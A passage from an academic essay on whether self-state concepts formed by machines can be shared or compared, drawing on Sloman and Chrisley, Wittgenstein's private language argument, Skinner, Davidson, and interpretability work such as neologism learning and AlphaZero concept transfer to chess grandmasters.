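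The comparison also helps Sloman and Chrisley's opponents, because physics provides an exact conversion between the two frames. If x′ is a position along the carriage, x is a position along the track, and the two scales lined up at time zero, then x = x′ + 20t. A cup 5 metres along the carriage is 65 metres along the track after three seconds. Each observer can work out the other's measurement because both know how the train is moving relative to the track. Sloman and Chrisley can reasonably say that A and B have no such knowledge about each other's private concepts, but a scientist who understood both machines might have it.

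The passenger and the person by the track can also easily agree on which cup they mean. In a lecture on physical objects and spatial thinking, Campbell (1994) argues that we can recognise objects as we do because an object's later condition is partly caused by its earlier one. States of a virtual machine also have causes and effects, which an engineer can trace. In that respect, A's being bogged down is more like the cup than like its location.

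### What the twins do not share

In the case of the twins, Sloman and Chrisley must be denying that the two concepts have the same extension. The concepts share an encoding, since the two classifiers match number for number. They also share a role, at least if we describe roles in general terms, because matching states bring them into use and the same consequences follow. Sloman and Chrisley therefore need C to cover only A's states, so that the two extensions have no members in common. If C covered every state, in any machine, that would produce certain readings, the twins' concepts would have the same extension.

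Nothing in the twins' histories supports that restriction, because their histories are the same. The twins differ in that each classifier receives readings from its own monitors. This is clearer if engineers pause A, copy the whole running system and start both copies. The categories in both copies then come from a single history, so if history fixed the meaning of C, both copies would have C and two systems would share it. Sloman and Chrisley would presumably say that each copy has its own concept from the moment of the split. In that case, the present connections alone make the concepts distinct, and history only explains why most pairs of machines have different sets of concepts.

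Proponents of this view could defend the restriction on sharing by pointing to the word "I". Twins who both think "I am cold" are thinking about different people, however alike the twins are, and we can see why without examining their histories. This seems right, and it is probably the most defensible form of the view. But it also makes the conclusion much less surprising, because we understand what other people mean by "I" even though we can't use it to refer to them.

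### Connecting the classifier to another machine

If A's concept C doesn't apply to B because A's monitors provide no information about B, engineers could change that by disconnecting A's classifier from A's monitors and connecting it to B's. In the case of the twins, with learning switched off, A's classifier would then categorize each of B's states as B's own classifier does. That looks a lot like applying C to B, and the results could be checked against B's own classifier.

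Sloman and Chrisley have a good answer to this simple version. The rest of A would still treat the classifier's output as a report on A. If C normally makes A abandon its current plan, A will abandon a good plan whenever B gets stuck, because it has mistaken B's state for its own rather than judged that B is in that state.

In a more careful version, the engineers could leave A's classifier in place, give A a copy of it connected to B, and let A store the copy's results separately and use them to predict B's behaviour. When the copy puts one of B's states in C, A predicts that B will drop its plan, and B does. It would be hard to maintain that A's judgement made no sense when it led to correct predictions. Sloman and Chrisley could reply that A now has a new concept, because C applied only to A's own states. But people often extend a concept to new cases, and we don't usually say that they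 have replaced it with another.

Wiring B's monitors to A's classifier is much less useful when the machines differ. Suppose B's monitors report the same two quantities as A's, but in the opposite order. When B is considering many options and making little progress, its monitors output (0.2, 0.8), which A's classifier treats as a state with few options and fast improvement. Engineers could correct the order once they knew what each monitor measured. If B's monitors measured things that A's did not, there might be no correct way to connect them. So the objection succeeds for very similar machines, but for others it depends on having a theory of both machines.

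It can also be unclear which monitors are internal to a system. In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott imagines teams of robots that sometimes act as one unit and sometimes as separate individuals. Such a team might model itself as a single creature with disconnected pieces. While the robots worked as a unit, a classifier in one could routinely sort states that arose in another, so there would be no obvious boundary for applying Sloman and Chrisley's restriction.

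### Meaning and the states being sorted

The claim that C has meaning only through its place among A's other concepts is the weakest part of the argument. Another agent, D, could have a classifier exactly like A's but monitors that measure battery temperature and memory use. If D's readings happened to follow the same pattern as A's, D would have the same categories in the same arrangement. A would use C when its planning was bogged down, and D would use the matching category when its battery was hot and its memory was nearly empty. If a concept's meaning depended only on its place in its set, A and D would have the same concept. This is implausible, and it would also contradict Sloman and Chrisley's own conclusion, because two systems would share a concept. Sloman and Chrisley's twins would share all of their concepts for the same reason.

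A more generous reading avoids this problem. By calling C causally indexical, Sloman and Chrisley imply that its connection to A's states is part of its meaning. They may be denying only that A defines C by a cause that others could also identify. On this reading, A and D have different concepts, as they should.

But on this reading, an outsider could describe C's content. If A uses C because its planner is bogged down, there is a fact about which states C tracks. An engineer can state that fact in terms of the architecture, then ask whether B's planner is in the same condition. Only A's way of picking out the condition, by recognising it without a description, stays private to A.

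Sloman's later article also makes it natural to think of self-monitoring as being about something beyond its own categories. A voltmeter can be wrong about the voltage, though not about what it measures the voltage to be. Similarly, a fault in A's monitors could put A in category C when its planning was going well, but this would be an error only if C is about the planning. (Whether A could have its own standard for applying C correctly is the issue in the private-language argument, Wittgenstein's case against purely private meanings.) Sloman also suggests that what people introspect may be as crude, compared with what is going on in their minds, as the ancient ideas of earth, air, fire and water. Those ideas were still about the physical world, and other people could understand them.

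In practice there may be no neat description of what a category tracks. McDermott gives the example of a robot with three kinds of skin sensor that respond differently to pressure. Together the sensors could distinguish most kinds of contact that matter to the robot, even though they detect nothing in particular, and the same readings could indicate different things in different environments. An outsider might need a very long description to capture such a category. Comparing categories would then be laborious, but the question of whether they match could still have an answer.

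Sloman and Chrisley's argument concerns categories that a system forms through self-organisation, by clustering its own states. It applies less directly to categories learned from reward, because reward ties a category to things outside the system. The question-answering agent's boundary between answering and deferring, for example, came from the penalty for mistakes, which anyone can look up. Two agents trained with the same penalty have categories tied to the same fact about the task, even if their internal signals look nothing alike. The exploring robot's condition for asking is also tied to the world, since it leads to a request that a human operator has to deal with.

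### Loar and McDermott

Two other theories lead to similar conclusions without relying on self-organisation. In *Phenomenal States*, first published in 1990, the philosopher Brian Loar starts from people's ability to recognise things they can't describe. For example, someone walking in the desert notices an unfamiliar plant and soon learns to pick out others of the same kind while thinking of them only as "those". Loar calls this a recognitional concept and argues that our concepts of our own experiences are recognitional too. A description of the brain wouldn't give anyone such a concept, because knowing a description isn't the same as being able to recognise something.

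For Loar, though, a recognitional concept of an experience picks out a physical state, and a scientific concept can pick out the same state. So it makes sense to ask whether somebody else is in that state, even if the two ways of thinking about it remain separate. Sloman and Chrisley reach a similar position on the generous reading, except that they would not allow the question to be asked using C itself.

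McDermott's theory relies on limits to what a system can learn about itself. McDermott imagines a robot that detects colours through three filters, like the three pigments in human eyes. A comparator works out how similar two colours are, and only its results reach the part of the robot that produces language. If we ask the robot how it knows that a house is green, it can say only that the house looks like other green things. Giving the robot more access to its own workings would only move the point at which its explanations stop. A robot that experienced colours as strings of 1s and 0s could not say how it told a 1 from a 0.

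Such a robot would believe that green things share a quality it cannot analyse. McDermott thinks that human qualia are the same sort of thing and exist only in a system's model of itself. He therefore sees no meaning in asking whether one person's red is like another's green, since that compares items in two separate self-models. The closest we can get is a comparison within one self-model, as when someone's colours switch and the person remembers how they used to look. Unlike Sloman and Chrisley's argument, McDermott's would also apply to a robot whose categories an engineer had installed by hand.

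McDermott still allows for many comparisons between systems. A robot's judgements of colour similarity could have the same structure as a person's, and outsiders could test whether they did. McDermott also expects robots to assume that other robots have the properties they find in themselves, as children do with other people. When a girl can't decide between chocolate and vanilla and her parents urge her to make a "choice", she attaches the word to the state she is in. When she later hears it used about other people, she assumes they are in a similar state. Her self-model already treated indecision as a kind of state, and the word could be shared because her parents could see when she was undecided.

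McDermott quotes the philosopher William Lycan in support of the claim about privacy. Lycan thinks the mind represents each sensation with an internal symbol that nobody else can use, so we shouldn't expect anyone to explain why a sensation feels the way it does. But the two disagree about what the symbol stands for. Lycan thinks that monitoring a sensation only makes us aware of a quality it already had, while McDermott thinks that self-modelling creates the quality. If Lycan is right, two people's sensations could be alike even though neither person could use the other's symbol. The exploring robot's condition for asking fits Lycan's view better here, because the robot's activations and their effects can be compared whether or not it has a model of itself.

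## The view that every concept needs public criteria

Sloman and Chrisley accept that a machine's private concept has meaning for that machine, and deny only that anyone could apply it to another machine. Other philosophers doubt that it would have meaning even for the first machine. They hold that a sign has meaning only if something other than the user's impression determines whether it is used correctly. On this view, a category that fails this condition isn't a concept for anyone, and other people could in principle learn any category that meets it.

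### The diary of the sensation "S"

The best-known argument for this view comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein asks whether there could be a language whose words refer to things that only the speaker can know. A secret code would not qualify, because other people could in principle work out what it means. Law's *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* gives the example of Samuel Pepys, whose private meanings others eventually worked out.

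Wittgenstein imagines a diarist who writes "S" in a calendar on each day that a certain sensation occurs. The diarist can't define "S" in ordinary words, because other people would then understand it. The diarist can only concentrate on the sensation while writing the sign, to fix the connection between them for the future.

Suppose the diarist first writes "S" on Monday and again on Tuesday. If Tuesday's "S" means whatever the diarist is feeling on Tuesday, the entry can't be false, so it records nothing. If it means the kind of sensation felt on Monday, something has to settle which later sensations are of that kind. Any two sensations are alike in some ways and different in others, and concentrating on a sensation doesn't pick out the likeness that matters. The diarist has only an impression that the same thing has come back. In that position, Wittgenstein writes, "whatever is going to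 seem right to me is right", so it makes no sense to talk about being right.

Ordinary words for sensations don't have this problem, because they have a place in a shared practice. A child who is hurt cries, and adults teach the child words to use instead of crying. The diarist's "S" has no such background and, so far, no use. Wittgenstein compares the case to a person's right hand giving the left hand money. The right hand can pass the money over and write a deed, and the left can write a receipt, but the practical consequences of a gift don't follow.

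The standard objection is that memory could supply the check. People rely on memory for public words too, since nobody consults a colour chart before calling a bus red. Wittgenstein replies with the example of a train timetable. Someone unsure when a train leaves might picture the timetable page, which can help because the picture can be right or wrong about a real page. If there were no page, consulting the picture would be like buying a second copy of a newspaper to check a story in the first.

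Philosophers disagree about what this reply achieves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, most early commentators thought Wittgenstein's point was that memory is fallible and nobody can correct a mistake about a private sensation, so talk of correctness is out of place. Critics answered that memory is just as fallible about public words, so the argument would rule out all language. Anthony Kenny replied that the diarist needs to remember what "S" means, which is different from never misapplying it. On the encyclopedia's own interpretation, nothing that happened on Monday gave "S" a meaning, so even a perfect memory of Monday would not help.

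In 1982, Saul Kripke proposed a more radical interpretation. Any finite list of sums, such as 7 + 14 = 21, fits both addition and strange rules that differ from addition only in cases nobody has tried. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about an individual settles which rule that person means by "plus". On this view, we say that people mean addition when they pass their community's tests for using the word. Other readers, known as "resolute", think Wittgenstein was showing that we have never given the phrase "private language" a clear sense, rather than trying to prove anything impossible.

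These interpretations have different consequences for a machine that works alone. On Kripke's, it would have no concepts, because no community tests its use of signs. The same would be true of a person isolated from birth who invented signs for local plants, which is hard to believe. On the encyclopedia's interpretation, this person can have a language, because the plants exist independently of anyone's impressions and the person can be wrong about them. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* contends that the diary argument cannot be cogent, partly because of languages that only one person happens to understand. That objection is weaker if the argument requires only a standard independent of the user's impressions, even if no one else is there to apply it.

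### Reward as a standard

A sign's usefulness could also provide a way to check the diarist's entries. Wittgenstein imagines the diarist discovering that a blood-pressure gauge shows a rise whenever "S" seems the right thing to write. The diarist can then report rising blood pressure without the gauge. The sign now has a use, and an entry is wrong if the pressure hasn't risen. It no longer matters whether the sensation was really the same as last time. Wittgenstein compares the private sensation to a knob that looks like part of a machine but isn't connected to anything.

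Machines differ from the diarist in that engineers can read their internal states. A machine's category is therefore closer to Pepys's code than to "S", and the diary argument doesn't directly refute Sloman and Chrisley, who never claimed that their machine's concepts were hidden. But it does challenge their claim that such a concept gets its meaning from its place in a self-organised set. Take the earlier classifier with units at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which puts a reading of 0.65 in the middle category. After the top unit drifts to 0.7, the same reading falls in the top category. The machine may have made a mistake the first time or the second, or it may have changed its categories. An engineer who could see every number in the classifier would still have no reason to choose one of these descriptions over the others.

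The question-answering agent loses 3 for a wrong answer, so it should answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above 0.75. If its boundary drifts down to 0.65, it will answer at p = 0.7 and lose 0.2 on average each time (0.7 − 3 × 0.3). Anyone who knows the penalty can show that this is a mistake, whatever the agent's own signals indicate. The agents that stopped answering at p = 0.8 after early bad luck were also mistaken, though they could never find out.

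External reward gives a self-state category a standard of success that other people can inspect, provided the reward depends on something other than the system's own verdict. A system that rewarded itself whenever its classification seemed right would be in the same position as Wittgenstein's diarist. Self-organised categories can also acquire a standard if the system uses them for something, and only a category that guides nothing has no standard at all. In Sloman and Chrisley's machine, for example, a category might cause the planner to drop its current plan, and the category would work badly if it kept stopping plans that were about to succeed.

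Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of simulated agents that began with no language. Each agent could observe its own state but not its partner's, and the task depended on both states. The agents could send each other only seven tokens, in episodes of ten steps, and learned from task reward alone. Their messages came to carry mainly information about the sender's own state. The task reward gives these messages a standard that the diarist's "S" lacked. A token can mislead the partner, so it can be wrong regardless of the sender's impression.

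The agents also received an echo of each message, which sometimes differed from the message they had meant to send, and they learned to detect the difference. According to Wu and Xiao, the environment supplied the echo, but the agents learned to keep a record of the intended message and to treat the echo as feedback on it. This is a small version of the distinction that the diarist couldn't draw, between what one meant to do and what one did. But the "private state" in this experiment is something the agent observes, so it is more like a card that only one player can see than like a mood. The experiment is therefore better evidence about messages describing a sender's situation than about concepts of the sender's inner workings.

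Reward also leaves much undecided because, as in Kripke's problem about "plus", any finite set of rewarded cases fits many different categories. The monkeys that learned to tell LSD from salt water treated lisuride as LSD, and nothing in their training made this right or wrong. Reward also sets a standard for actions rather than descriptions, so an agent can be right to defer even if "unsure" is the wrong word for its state.

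### How communities teach words for private events

People learn words for feelings from other people, who can't feel what they feel. Skinner (1945), in *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, tried to explain how this is possible. When a child learns "red", the adult can see the tomato too and can approve at the right moments. With a toothache, the adult has no access to the event that the child is supposed to name. Skinner described four ways around this and thought there were no others:

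- Adults can go by public events that usually accompany the feeling. They teach a child to say "that hurts" after a hard knock.
- They can go by other responses to the same feeling. A child who groans and holds a hand to the jaw learns to say "toothache".
- People learn to describe their own visible behaviour, and continue to use the description when the behaviour becomes too slight for anyone else to notice. Someone who has learned to say "I'm talking to myself" while muttering can also say it about silent speech.
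- People extend words from public things to feelings that share some property with them. "Agitated" and "ebullient" described stirred and boiling liquids as well as moods.

All of these connections are loose. A hard knock doesn't always hurt, and people groan for many reasons. "I'm hungry" might reflect a missed meal, a readiness to eat or pangs in the stomach, and listeners will usually accept it in any of these cases. Skinner thought this was why terms for private events "have never formed a stable and acceptable vocabulary". He argued that loose training also keeps speakers from knowing themselves clearly, because people learn to tell their own states apart partly through this training.

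Skinner and Wittgenstein both hold that the standard for correctly using words about private events comes from other people, but they disagree about the role of the events themselves. Wittgenstein thinks a private event is irrelevant to a word's meaning once the word has a public use, whereas Skinner thinks the event helps control what the speaker says, though imprecisely. Skinner's account therefore allows that a trainer with better access to these events could teach a more precise vocabulary.

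People who train machines can often observe the internal states they are teaching the machines to report. Skinner warned that exposing inner events in a laboratory wouldn't fully solve the problem of privacy, because those events would still be hidden from the people who teach the words in ordinary conversation. With a machine, the teaching can happen in the laboratory, where software can read the machine's activations at every step and base the reward on them. For example, an engineer could reward a planning machine for reporting "bogged down" only when its planner had run for ten seconds without improving the plan. A parent teaching a child the word "toothache" can't check the child's pain this way. Even the experimenters who taught pigeons to report their drug states knew which drug they had injected, but not exactly what it was doing to the bird.

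Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a language model that correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. They regard this as a minimal case of introspection. Whatever evidence the model used, people can check its report against the setting. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a proposal to make models' self-reports more reliable generally by training them on many introspective questions with answers that a computer can verify, but considers current models a long way from this. The proposal would help most if accuracy carried over to questions that nobody can verify. That is uncertain because, as with "agitated", a word taught in public cases may refer to any of several things in a private one.

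### Words that language models inherit

Language models learned most of their words for inner states from human writing. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which applies Wittgenstein's later philosophy to these models, holds that public criteria that have become stable in practice determine whether a word is used correctly, rather than an inspection of internal states. By this standard, a model can correctly describe a character in a novel as "anxious", but its use of the word about itself is harder to assess. The criteria people use for each other include trembling, sweating and avoiding things, and a model that only produces text does none of these.

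In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) investigated where models' statements about themselves come from, using two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published their training text. The standard denial of being conscious was almost absent from the text on which the models first trained, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used later. For OLMo 2, the first stage used about 4 trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) and the later one about 0.6 billion. Leaving out from the prompt the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak changed the trained models' self-descriptions more than any rewording of the question that Šekrst tried.

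Šekrst proposes two conditions for treating such a statement as evidence of what it reports. It must be about the machine that produces it, and it must depend on the state it describes. None of the models met both conditions, and Šekrst draws the same conclusion about their denials of consciousness as about their claims to it. The largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, so much larger systems might behave differently. But the way these models learned the words gives little reason to expect their statements to depend on the states they describe. The people who choose example dialogues, or mark one answer as better than another, see only text, whereas the parents in Skinner's example could see the child holding its jaw.

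Whereas the diarist has a sensation but no standard for using "S", a model that produces "I feel anxious" uses a word with a well-established standard but may have no state that the word describes.

### Could a whole system of concepts be untranslatable?

Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we can't make sense of a way of thinking that is entirely closed to us, which some people imagine a machine could have. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience. Several thinkers had claimed that other cultures, or scientists of other periods, had schemes that could not be translated into ours, but Davidson noted that they usually explained these schemes in plain English.

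Davidson begins by linking conceptual schemes to languages, so that two people share a scheme if each can translate what the other says. A completely different scheme would then require a language with no significant part that we could translate. But we would need some reason to think it was a language. Speaking involves many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how we could attribute these to a creature without understanding any of its words.

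Davidson rejects the reply that an alien scheme could fit the facts even though we couldn't translate it. He argues that fitting all the evidence is just being true, so such a scheme would be largely true but untranslatable, and that we don't understand truth in another language independently of translation. When we explain that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, we have already translated it. A chain of translators wouldn't help either. If we could translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian told us that Plutonian translates into Saturnian but not into English, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the speaker.

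On Davidson's account, interpreting anyone requires assuming that they are right about most things. If a friend with good eyesight and a clear view calls a ketch a yawl (both are two-masted sailing boats, but the rear mast is in a different place), the friend probably uses "yawl" differently and hasn't misjudged where the mast is. The same reasoning works for simple machines. Suppose the exploring robot had a lamp labelled "stuck" that came on while the robot was still moving at full speed. If the robot nearly always reached a dead end ten seconds later, operators would do better to interpret the lamp as meaning "about to get stuck" than to call this an error.

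Davidson's argument is strong against the idea of a wholly alien mind. If we could not make sense of anything a machine did as expressing a belief or an aim, we would have no grounds for saying that it had concepts we couldn't grasp rather than no concepts. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes even this result, arguing that Davidson equivocates when he moves from the claim that there are no untranslatable languages to the claim that there are no alternative conceptual schemes.

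The argument is much weaker against a few unfamiliar categories in a machine that we otherwise understand. Davidson writes that "we can be clear about breakdowns in translation when they are local enough". One language may have a simple word for a set of things that another language has no word for, and speakers can identify the mismatch because both can talk about the things themselves. The exploring robot's condition for asking could easily be such a case. Its operators have no word for exactly the occasions when it asks, but they can replay the recordings and list them. Davidson's method also starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true, and the robot has no sentences. So his argument doesn't guarantee that the robot's category has an English equivalent, but his account of local mismatches suggests that we can compare that category with ours.

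### What public criteria leave open

Public criteria answer the claim of incomparability fairly well for role and extension. Suppose two agents have learned well under the same penalty, but an internal number that rises with the chance of being right in one agent falls with it in the other. Anyone who matches the agents' states by the chance of success can say that the second agent is in a state in which the first would defer, and can check whether this is true. Sloman and Chrisley could object that "a state in which answering isn't worthwhile" is an outsider's concept, not the agent's own. But the reward gives the agent's category no further content to be right or wrong about.

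Public criteria don't fix the encoding, because the reward is the same whether high or low numbers lead the agent to defer. Wittgenstein's comparison with the unconnected knob suggests that the encoding is irrelevant to the concept. This seems right for two numbers that carry the same information, but encodings can also differ in what they measure. Suppose one agent's number measures how far its best answer beats the next best, and the other's measures how familiar the question looks. If the familiar questions in training were also the ones with a clear best answer, both agents will have learned to defer on the same questions. But when a question has familiar wording and two almost equally good answers, the first agent defers and the second answers. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the reward alone.

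## The view that unfamiliar machine concepts can be taught to people

A person could find out what each of these agents had learned by studying enough cases. Given a few hundred questions, sorted by whether the agent answered or deferred, most people would probably notice that one agent defers when two answers are close and the other defers when the wording is unfamiliar. They could then invent a word for each condition and apply it to new questions. Several researchers at Google DeepMind think people should treat machine concepts in general as unfamiliar vocabulary they can learn.

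### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and even those that seem shared, such as positive sentiment in a review, probably cover different cases for each. They conclude that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, is a communication problem, and that people need words to convey human concepts to machines and machine concepts to people.

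A new word also guards against the common mistake of assuming that a machine's category matches the human one. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of text, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label like "sentiment-M", to remind people that the two categories probably differ.

Their criterion for a good new word is that it should be useful in many situations and still tell the listener something. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be used, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. By this standard, a full record of a network's activations is too detailed to serve as a vocabulary, and "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too general. The concept should also be just beyond what the learner already understands. These guidelines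 are sensible, but they offer no way to measure whether a word is too specific or too general.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe any concept in existing words, but argue that new words are still needed because long descriptions are too clumsy to use. People who had no word for "house", for example, would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. Their position is therefore milder than the paper's title suggests. They do not claim that machine concepts are untranslatable, and the gaps they describe resemble the local mismatches between languages that Davidson allowed.

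Their first two examples convey human concepts to a machine. Gemma, a Google model, was bad at writing to a requested length. The researchers took prompts that began "Ensure that the response is" and specified 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, and replaced "ensure" with a new word that they trained on responses of the right length. On new instructions, Gemma never met the limits with the ordinary word but often did with the new one. The second word stood for diversity. When the researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number picked at random. If Gemma had been equally likely to guess each number, ten guesses would have had a 69% chance. The new word, trained on sets of varied answers from a stronger model, made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

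A third word was meant to convey a machine's concept to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each instruction and scored them, and the researchers trained the word to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" this word, but refused to provide "unsafe" recipes when asked for one that was "extremely not" this word. From this, a reader could learn that Gemma ranks refusals very low. The effect on the scores was small, though, with answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" requests and 3.2 for "extremely not" requests.

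### Training a single word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed the method further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each word of its input as a list of numbers, the word's embedding, and the method changes only one of these lists:

1. The researchers freeze the model, so that none of its existing numbers can change.
2. They add a new word, and start its embedding as a copy of an ordinary word unrelated to the concept.
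3. They collect examples. Each has a question followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", a response that shows the concept, and a response of the model's usual kind.
4. They adjust the embedding, in small steps, to make the first response more probable and the second less so by comparison.
5. They ask the model what the word means.
6. They put the model's definition in place of the word and check whether it has the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation.

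The rest of the model stays the same, so the new word can only draw on distinctions the model could already make. Step 5 is the surprising one because the training examples never describe the concept.

The main tests used a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and seven concepts, with 2,100 training examples for each. The table shows how far, as a percentage, each method moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples. A score of 100% means the model matched the examples.

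| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The best-known result came from an earlier, informal trial. The researchers had trained a word for single-sentence answers and prompted Gemma for ten synonyms. Its output falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. Few people would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one, but requesting lack answers cut Gemma's average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. That closed about 65% of the gap between its usual answers and the training examples, which averaged 1.2 sentences. One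 lack answer, a recipe for tiramisu, ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an informal account of the work, adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" is closer in tone to the new word than the phrase the researchers had in mind. The case also shows why the substitution test is necessary. Gemma's explanation of the word was false but contained a synonym that worked, and nobody could have discovered this just by reading the explanation.

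The other synonyms are weaker evidence of self-description. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's leading synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". In both cases Gemma may have been describing the word's starting point. "Accurate" passes part of the substitution test, closing 27% of the gap for short answers. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports the same problem in models that handle images, which tended to describe a learned token as the ordinary token it started from. But the starting point can't explain all the synonyms, because the word for long answers also began as "accurate" and Gemma's synonyms for it included "extensive" and "lengthy".

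The long definitions have a different problem. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers into an instruction. If Gemma's answers were themselves flattering, Gemini could have described that flattery even if the answers were inaccurate about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with "like". Other ways of producing definitions don't rely on the model's own account. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate model to turn learned embeddings into descriptions, which kept 32% of the original effect on average. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search that builds a definition piece by piece and keeps the version that best predicts the training examples.

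People can also use a new word without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for the concept "likely", meaning an answer that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples, and 67% of the time when it contained the trained word. A user could request likely answers with this word and usually get them without knowing what makes an answer likely.

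### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be read from its network. Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts that people didn't already have.

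They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so each position supplied a line of play that it preferred and others that it rejected. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·a⁺ₜ ≥ v·a⁻ₜ at every step t

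Here a⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, a⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line, and v·a measures how far the activations point along v. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the total size of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. Each v was a candidate concept, meaning something that AlphaZero's preferred plan had more of than the alternatives. (The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.)

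The researchers then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. If the concept was real and useful, this should improve the early version's play on the rest more than training on random positions would. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they tried to rebuild each v from patterns of activation that occur in AlphaZero's games, then from patterns that occur in human games, and kept it only if the AlphaZero patterns were consistently more accurate. That removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

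The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts at any stage.

All four improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. The largest individual gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give its standard error as 0.12. Counting each concept once puts the standard error nearer 0.3, but the gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

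It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later. The grandmasters may have learned this concept, or they may have learned only that the answers in this study tended to be strange, and so looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think that players of this strength look for such moves anyway. The early versions of AlphaZero had a comparison group trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. One that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to show which of the two they learned.

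Even the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept had in common. This counts against expecting every machine concept to become a word. Teaching the concepts still looks promising, though, because people seem able to learn part of a category from examples before anyone can define it.

### Matching messages by the beliefs they produce

Teaching by example does not establish how to tell whether a human word matches a machine's signal. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed a criterion for messages that artificial agents invent, which are usually long lists of numbers. On their account, two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

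The calculation uses Bayes' rule. If a speaker in situation x sends message m with probability p(m|x), a listener who hears m should believe x with probability

p(x|m) = p(m|x)p(x) / Σ p(m|x′)p(x′)

where the sum covers every possible situation x′. To compare two messages, we measure the distance between the beliefs they produce, using D = Σ p(x|m) ln[p(x|m)/p(x|m′)]. This is zero when the beliefs are identical. The full criterion averages D over the different things that a listener might already know.

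Suppose a robot meets dead ends, rough ground and open ground equally often. It beeps 80% of the time in dead ends, 40% of the time on rough ground and never on open ground. The table shows how often human operators driving the same robot say "I'm stuck" or "hard going" in each situation.

| Message | Used in dead ends | Used on rough ground | Belief in dead end | Belief in rough ground | Distance from the beep |
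|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep | 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| "I'm stuck" | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
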